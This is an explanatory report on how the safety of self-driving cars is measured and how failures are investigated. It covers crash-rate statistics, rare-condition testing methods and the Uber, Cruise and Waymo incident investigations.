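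A small fleet drives too few miles for even a perfect record to show much about its safety. Tesla's robotaxis had covered 380,000 miles without a safety monitor by July. Even with no injury crashes, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 7.9 per million miles, twice Waymo's benchmark for human drivers. Tesla's cars have driven many more miles under driver supervision, but the crash rate for those miles reflects both the car and the driver.

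Jang works around the missing mileage by comparing the mix of crash types. Single-vehicle crashes made up 0.19 to 0.56 times as large a share of crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. For crashes in which one car turns across another's path, the ratio was 0.23 to 0.46. However, a small share doesn't imply a low rate. If a company's cars hit poles twice as often as human drivers do but had ten times as many other crashes, poles would account for a smaller share of its crashes than of human drivers' crashes. Nearly four fifths of the driverless crashes were Waymo's, so the mix describes the other companies poorly.

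*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that the incident rate for the whole American industry fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. It calculates the 2025 mileage by scaling up Waymo's miles using an assumed market share, which its two sources put at 49 and 68 per cent. The crash count is just as uncertain, because NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting minor damage in June 2025. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore come from fewer reports of minor crashes.

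### What a good average can hide

Suppose a model fails at a rate of r in ordinary driving and 100 times as often in a condition that makes up 0.1 per cent of its miles, such as passing cyclists beside parked vans at dusk. The average is

0.999 · r + 0.001 · 100r = 1.099r

If one mile in a thousand is a hundred times as dangerous as the rest, the average crash rate rises by about 10 per cent. Nobody could notice that rise in Waymo's total of 183 injury crashes, because chance alone makes the count uncertain by about 15 per cent in either direction.

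Someone who knew which condition to check could easily see the problem, because about 17 of the 183 crashes would have happened within just 271,000 miles and the other 166 over 271 million. Waymo's published breakdowns by city and crash type help somewhat. They show, for instance, that 88 of the 183 injury crashes were front-to-rear, the group with the smallest reduction (48 per cent). But a crash type describes what happened, not the conditions that led to it. Even a breakdown by all the conditions used to specify a domain would help only if the dangerous condition were among them.

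### Searching for the bad condition

Engineers use subset discovery, also known as slice discovery, to find groups of scenes that nobody has named and on which the model performs poorly. They run the model on test scenes, record its errors, and use another network to turn each scene into a string of numbers, so that similar scenes have similar strings. A program then groups similar scenes that are prone to error, and a person tries to identify what the scenes in each group share. In 2022, Stanford researchers tested one such method, Domino, on 1,235 problems, mostly with ordinary and medical images, in which they already knew the weak group. Domino found it in 36 per cent of them. The search can fail if the strings of numbers don't capture the relevant feature, such as a reflection in a window. If the search tests 10,000 harmless groups at the usual 5 per cent significance level, about 500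 will seem weak by chance, so engineers have to confirm each finding on new data.

Subset discovery can't find failures in scenes that nobody has recorded. Adaptive stress testing creates such scenes in simulation. A second program controls the things the car can't, such as when the door opens, how sharply the cyclist swerves and how noisy the camera image is. It receives a reward when the car fails and a penalty for every unlikely event it uses. In effect, it looks for the sequence of events x₁, x₂, … that leads to a failure with the largest value of

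log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + …

where p is the probability of each event. Suppose the car hits the cyclist if she swerves unusually far (1 in 1,000) while the detector reacts late (1 in 100), and also if she falls directly in front of it (1 in 1,000,000). The combined chance of the first sequence is 1 in 100,000 if the two events are independent, so the program prefers it. It gives engineers a plausible failure to study, but not the total failure rate, because there may be thousands of other sequences that it did not report.

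Importance sampling does estimate the rate. It corrects for overrepresented dangerous conditions, as Wiesbrock's weighting of test results does, but scene by scene. If p(x) is the real probability of a scene, q(x) its probability in the test and N the number of simulated scenes, the estimate is

failure rate = (1/N) · Σ p(x)/q(x), added up over the scenes in which the model failed

Suppose a van door opens in 1 of 1,000 passes, and the model fails only when the door opens, in a tenth of those passes. Its true failure rate is then 1 in 10,000. An ordinary simulation of 10,000 passes has a 37 per cent chance of containing no failures. If engineers make the door open in half of the passes, they can expect about 500 failures, each given a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002 to correct for the extra door openings. The estimated rate is 500 × 0.002 ÷ 10,000, or 1 in 10,000, with a typical error of about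 4 per cent. Ordinary simulation would need around five million passes for the same precision.

In 2023, a team led from the University of Michigan reported in *Nature* that a method of this kind made such tests 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They used reinforcement learning to teach the simulated traffic when to make a dangerous move, and removed the uneventful moments from its training data so it could learn from the rare critical ones. They also drove a real automated car on test tracks among simulated vehicles.

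Both p and q can be wrong. If doors actually open in 1 of 300 passes, the estimate in the example is too low by a factor of more than three, however many passes the engineers simulate. If the test never includes a reflection in the van's window, the sum leaves out failures caused by reflections, and the narrow margin of error does not account for them.

Other methods produce more test scenes without estimating a rate. Generative models like the one Waymo uses can turn one recorded near miss into hundreds of variations with different light, weather or vehicles. In metamorphic testing, engineers change a scene in a way that has a known correct effect. For example, repainting the van should not alter how much room the car leaves the cyclist, so nobody has to work out the ideal path for every new scene. Engineers can also count how many of the network's units their tests have activated. Wiesbrock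 notes that these counts can point to systematic errors but don't prove that a system is good enough for its purpose.

### Whether simulated failures are real

A model may fail in simulation because the rendered cyclist looks unrealistic, yet drive safely past a real one. The reverse error is more dangerous. If the simulator leaves out something that would make the model fail, such as the way wet asphalt reflects headlights, no number of simulated drives will reveal the problem.

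Engineers can check the first kind of error directly. They take a random sample of 50 simulated failures, rebuild them on a track with a dummy cyclist, and see how many recur. If 40 do, roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the simulated failures are probably real. To look for the second kind, they have to start with near misses from real roads, recreate them in the simulator and count how often the model fails there too. This test is harder to pass and more informative, because the simulator's designers did not choose the scenes. But it reveals little about conditions in which the fleet has never driven.

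Waymo's reconstruction of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, shows how much such results depend on the choice of scenes. The researchers simulated the crashes with the Waymo system in place of a human driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The second figure is more impressive, because a car that obeys speed limits and stops at red lights will avoid most crashes caused by speeding or running red lights. But these were all crashes that human drivers had failed to avoid, and a learned model may have weaknesses that people don't share. A collection of human crashes will contain few scenes that expose those weaknesses.

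### What a published figure should state

A reader could learn where and how often a model fails from a statement like this one, with invented numbers: "Version 14 drove 32 million miles without a human driver between March and April. It passed cyclists beside parked vehicles at dusk 12,000 times and left them less than 1.5 metres of space three times, a rate of 1 in 4,000 (95 per cent interval: 1 in 19,400 to 1 in 1,370)." The statement includes the software version, the condition, the number of encounters, the definition of a failure and the uncertainty. A reader could not get this information about cyclists at dusk from a crash rate for all driving.

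The company would have to publish such a line for every condition in its declared domain, including those with too few encounters for a useful estimate. It would also have to state whether it chose the conditions before or after seeing the results, since it could divide the data in many ways and report the most favorable one. For groups found through subset discovery, it would report the failure rate on new data. Simulated results would go in a separate column, with the assumed frequency of each condition and the share of simulated failures that recurred on a test track.

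Teoh and colleagues want the federal government to require companies to report miles by month and place, divided into driverless and supervised operation, and to provide crash records that researchers can use without reading hundreds of descriptions. Waymo already publishes its miles by area and each crash and its outcome, but not rates for each software version, encounters by condition or near misses. It could probably produce the missing figures, because it records its driving in far more detail than any police force does, but outsiders can't reconstruct them from crash reports.

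## What could be explained after real failures

The crash reports that companies file with regulators usually show what a car hit and from which side, but not why the car drove as it did. After a few failures, investigators have also examined the car's internal records. These cases show whether investigators can, in practice, explain a failure despite the model's opacity. The questions for each case are what failed, whether the developer had declared the condition beforehand, how investigators found the cause, and how anyone verified the fix.

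### Tempe, 2018

In March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 70 km/h, with an operator behind the wheel. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the federal accident investigators' report, uses the car's log to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

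| Seconds before impact | System's label for the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Stationary and along the next lane in turn |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
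| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system detected the pedestrian early enough to stop. But it predicted movement partly from an object's earlier positions, and it discarded those positions whenever it relabelled the object. After most of these changes it treated her as stationary, although she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

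The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared violent manoeuvres after false alarms. Even without the delay, braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, because the software limited how quickly it could build up. The operator had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety management as a contributing factor.

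Uber knew that people crossed away from crosswalks but left it to the operators to handle them. The operators' training covered such crossings, and they told investigators that they saw these routinely. The fleet had also driven that route about 50,000 times.

Investigators found the cause by reading the logged labels and predicted paths, without interpreting a neural network. The log doesn't show why the label kept switching between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, but Uber could still reduce the danger by keeping an object's earlier positions when its label changes. It also allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, removed the one-second delay before braking and kept Volvo's own emergency brake switched on.

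To check the changes, Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away, began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her. This is good evidence about that one scene, but the simulation may not have tested whether the car would have coped with a changing label, because the new version labelled her correctly at that distance. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h).

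### San Francisco, 2023

In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then drove on for about six metres with her underneath. Cruise (2024) released a technical analysis it had commissioned from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent went through the car's perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame and interviewed Cruise employees.

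The system had correctly tracked the woman as a pedestrian until shortly after the first car hit her. It had checked whether she or that car would cross its path, but not whether they would collide with each other. She landed in the automated car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and braking any later than that could not have prevented contact. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but would not have driven on afterwards.

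The car drove on because the system wrongly registered a side collision. The software was designed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision, whereas an emergency stop would have kept the car in place. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the system kept searching for a place to stop. It ended the manoeuvre only when one wheel turned differently from the others.

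Exponent traced the wrong conclusion about the collision to an inaccurate track, the system's running estimate of where the woman was. Exponent also found that the system's intermittent classification of her made no difference, because the system responded in the same way to a collision with anything other than a vehicle. The published report is heavily redacted, so outsiders can't follow every step from the sensor data to the inaccurate track. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, had to base his independent analysis on this public version.

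Incomplete disclosure was a bigger obstacle here than opaque software, because regulators can't investigate a movement they don't know about. By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged her. Cruise's representatives played or tried to play the full video to officials, but connection problems disrupted several showings and nobody pointed out the dragging.

A month after the crash, Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) described the dangerous condition as a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise used past driving data and simulations to estimate that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. According to the report, the car would have stayed where it was if it had been running the updated software.

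No company could confirm that fix by waiting to see whether the problem recurred. By the rule of three, showing that the new rate is below the old one would take between 30 million and 300 million miles without such a collision. The evidence therefore has to come from simulation, but the recall gives a result only for the original crash. The recall also dealt only with what a car does after a collision, while NHTSA had opened its investigation to find out whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians in general, including in crosswalks.

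### School buses, 2025 and 2026

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the software had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. While a car waited, this feature could treat it as an obstruction and make it drive on.

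The feature existed before the fault, which began with a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. Waymo's change to one part of the system therefore caused a failure through another part. The recall identifies the change in the prediction method, but not which model was involved or what it predicted about the buses. The form's component entry covers the whole driving software.

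Waymo had not declared school buses to be outside its domain. It noticed the first known case, on 22 September, through its own monitoring. In October its engineers investigated why such events had become more frequent and identified the cause. Waymo installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It says it had successfully validated the fix first, but does not describe the tests. It reported no collisions and linked 12 traffic citations to the fault.

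Austin ISD, the city's school district, recorded a higher count of 19 violations during the autumn, an average of 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not yet have received the update. By 1 December the district had counted a 20th citation, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. At least eight of the 20 were therefore not among the 12 that Waymo linked to this fault.

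A later case shows that the same violation can have a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident in Austin on 12 January. In clear daylight, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus with flashing lights. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

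The exchange gives investigators the immediate reason in plain words, but it doesn't show why the car needed to ask. The November fix, as the recall describes it, could not have prevented a person from giving a wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

In November 2026 the regulator opened a formal review of the recall, covering 2,895 cars. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the regulator also wants to find out what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

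Waymo's reply deserves some weight. About 20 school weeks have passed since March, and Austin's autumn rate would have produced about 30 violations in that time. Chance could not explain such a drop. But citations depend on a camera or a police officer catching the car, and a drop in citations doesn't show which change worked. The software may have improved, or the remote assistants may have become more careful. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, counted two failed fixes and asked how the public could trust a company's next claim to have solved a problem.

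### What investigators would lose with an end-to-end model

In all these cases, investigators or engineers could use named intermediate results, such as "bicycle" or "side collision". An end-to-end model may provide none, and investigators would then have to run an experiment on the recorded scene for each missing log entry.

| What the readable outputs showed | Experiment on an end-to-end model |
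|---|---|
| Uber: the label for the woman kept changing | Remove the bicycle and see whether the car brakes earlier |
| Uber: the system discarded her earlier positions | Hide the earlier images and see whether the planned path changes |
| Cruise: the system wrongly found a side collision | Move the point of impact and see whether the car still pulls over |
| Waymo: the car concluded that it was in the way | Remove the traffic around the bus and see whether the car keeps waiting |

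Investigators could have learned much of what mattered in Tempe from such experiments. If the car had braked for the same woman at a crosswalk, they would have learned the condition under which it failed. But they would not have found a rule to correct, so Uber would have had to retrain the network and test it again. Experimenters also learn only about the things they think to change. Exponent could inspect Cruise's map and see that a lane edge was wrong, whereas someone limited to experiments would first have had to suspect the map.

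In October 2024, the American regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a system of this less readable kind, after four crashes in poor visibility caused by conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian. Tesla's manuals had warned that bright light and poor visibility can impair the system, but the driver had to notice these conditions and take over.

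Investigators can't tell from the crashes alone which part failed. Glare may have erased the pedestrian from the camera image. The image may have shown her clearly enough, but the network didn't use that information. Or the system may have had a check for poor visibility that warned the driver too late. Investigators could distinguish the first two cases by checking whether a person can find the pedestrian in the recorded images. They could then reduce the glare in the images and run the model again. For the third case, they would need a record of when the check reacted and what the driver did next. All of this requires recordings and software that the manufacturer controls.

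### What the car has to record

Regulators already require some records, but these mainly establish who was driving and what happened. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a log of when the system is switched on, asks the driver to take over or starts an emergency manoeuvre, among other events. Each entry has a time, and investigators must be able to identify the software version. The UN rules of June 2026 require automated driving systems in general to store safety-relevant data.

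An event log could have shown that the Cruise car detected a collision, moved again and stopped. To find that the car had wrongly classified the collision as a side collision, investigators also needed the software's intermediate results. With an end-to-end model, they can learn more only by running the model again, so they need the complete sensor data, which takes far more storage. Ten cameras that each take ten two-megapixel colour images a second produce 600 megabytes a second before compression, or 18 gigabytes in half a minute.

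A car can't keep everything at that rate, so something has to trigger the recording. Collisions alone would be too narrow a trigger, because no Waymo hit anything when it passed the buses in Austin. Some of the outside evidence there came from cameras on the buses. A better set of triggers would include near misses, paths rejected by an independent check, requests for remote help, and any outside report that reaches the company before the car overwrites its data.

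Investigators can play back a recording to see what the system computed at the time, as the NTSB and Exponent did, or rerun the software on the recorded inputs, possibly after changing something. A rerun needs the exact model version, the map, the sensor calibration, any random starting numbers and the messages from remote assistants. Investigators should always run the original version unchanged first. If it does not repeat the failure, the setup is missing something, so a new version's success in that setup proves little.

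Comparing model versions is especially useful when a failure appears after an update. For the school buses, engineers could run the same recorded encounters with the software from before and after 20 August. They could then put the old prediction method into the new release and change nothing else. If the cars waited for the buses again, this would show directly that the prediction method had caused the change. But once the new software moves the car differently, the rerun has to be a closed-loop simulation.

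### Which factors were enough, and which had to be there

A rerun with one change can miss causes that would each produce the same outcome alone, like the cyclist and the red light, so investigators may have to change several factors at once. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of explanation. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of factors that still causes the crash when all others are removed, which is what an engineer needs to reproduce it. To prevent the crash, the engineer needs a necessary explanation, a minimal set of factors whose removal stops it. A set is minimal if none of its factors is superfluous, so a crash can have several explanations of each kind.

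In one example, a simulated car crashes on a track with six obstacles. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. The car hits obstacle 6, so removing that one would be a trivial solution. Removing only obstacle 3 does not prevent the crash, because obstacle 1 has the same effect. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, although those two alone could not cause it. An engineer who knew only that 3, 5 and 6 were sufficient might remove obstacle 3 and wrongly expect the problem to disappear.

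Finding such sets takes many simulations, since 19 obstacles can be present or absent in 524,288 combinations. Yaacov and colleagues first try 50 random changes to the obstacles and note which ones alter the outcome. An obstacle gets a responsibility score of 1/n, where n is the size of the smallest successful set it belongs to. The program then removes obstacles in order of score until the crash no longer happens, and puts back those that made no difference.

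The team tested this on neural controllers in two driving simulators, LiteRacer and MetaDrive, with 15 to 19 obstacles and 100 failures for each of 15 track configurations. The method always needed fewer runs than a systematic search that starts with the smallest sets. The reduction ranged from about 5 to 78 per cent and was generally smaller in MetaDrive, where the count fell only from 340 runs to 324 on the curved track with 19 obstacles.

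The researchers also used the necessary sets to look for a similar scene in which the car does not crash. With 400 runs per failure, their method always found one in LiteRacer, but so did random changes. In MetaDrive it did not always find one, but it succeeded more often than random changes or DeCaF, an existing method. The scenes it found were also closer to the original in almost every setting. On MetaDrive's mixed track with 19 obstacles, their average distance from the original was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for DeCaF and 0.29 for random changes.

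The method works with an end-to-end model because it needs only a simulator and the outcome of each run. But the obstacles in these tests stood still, and the program could remove any of them without affecting the others. In the San Francisco crash, removing the first car would also have changed where the pedestrian was. The result also describes only the scene, not what the network computed. If a carmaker learns that two parked vans and a cyclist had to be present for a failure to occur, it still has to change how its model responds to them.

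The distinction is still useful for reading the investigations. According to Exponent, the Cruise car moved again because it wrongly detected a side collision and its map was mislabelled. Correcting either error would probably have kept the car still, so each was necessary and neither was enough alone. In Tempe, an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, and software that remembered where the woman had been might have done the same. The causal analysis doesn't determine which of these to call the probable cause. That depends on who was responsible for what, and on which change would prevent the most future crashes.

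### Whether the whole class of failure is gone

A company that has explained one failure can correct its cause and rerun the scene. To claim that it has eliminated the whole class of failures, it first has to define the class by what the car does wrong, not by the cause. "Passing a stopped school bus" covers both a car whose software wrongly determined that the car was in the way and a car that received a wrong answer. If Waymo defined the class by the first error alone, it could eliminate that error and still have cars passing stopped school buses.

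A convincing check would then use many scenes. Waymo could collect every recorded encounter with a stopped school bus, set some aside before its engineers begin work on the fix, and run the old and new versions of the software on all of them. In simulation, it could vary the light, the position of the bus and the traffic behind it, and include wrong or late answers from remote assistants. Waymo would also have to check for new faults. The feature that caused the violations was meant to keep the road clear for priority vehicles, so a car that waits longer might block an ambulance.

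The last step is to count failures per bus encounter on the road. At Austin's autumn rate of 1.5 violations a week, there would be only a 5 per cent chance of two ordinary school weeks without a violation if nothing had changed. Showing a tenfold reduction would take about 20 weeks without a violation, and longer if the cars met fewer buses. The company should publish the number of encounters, because violations could also fall during a school holiday simply because the cars meet fewer buses.
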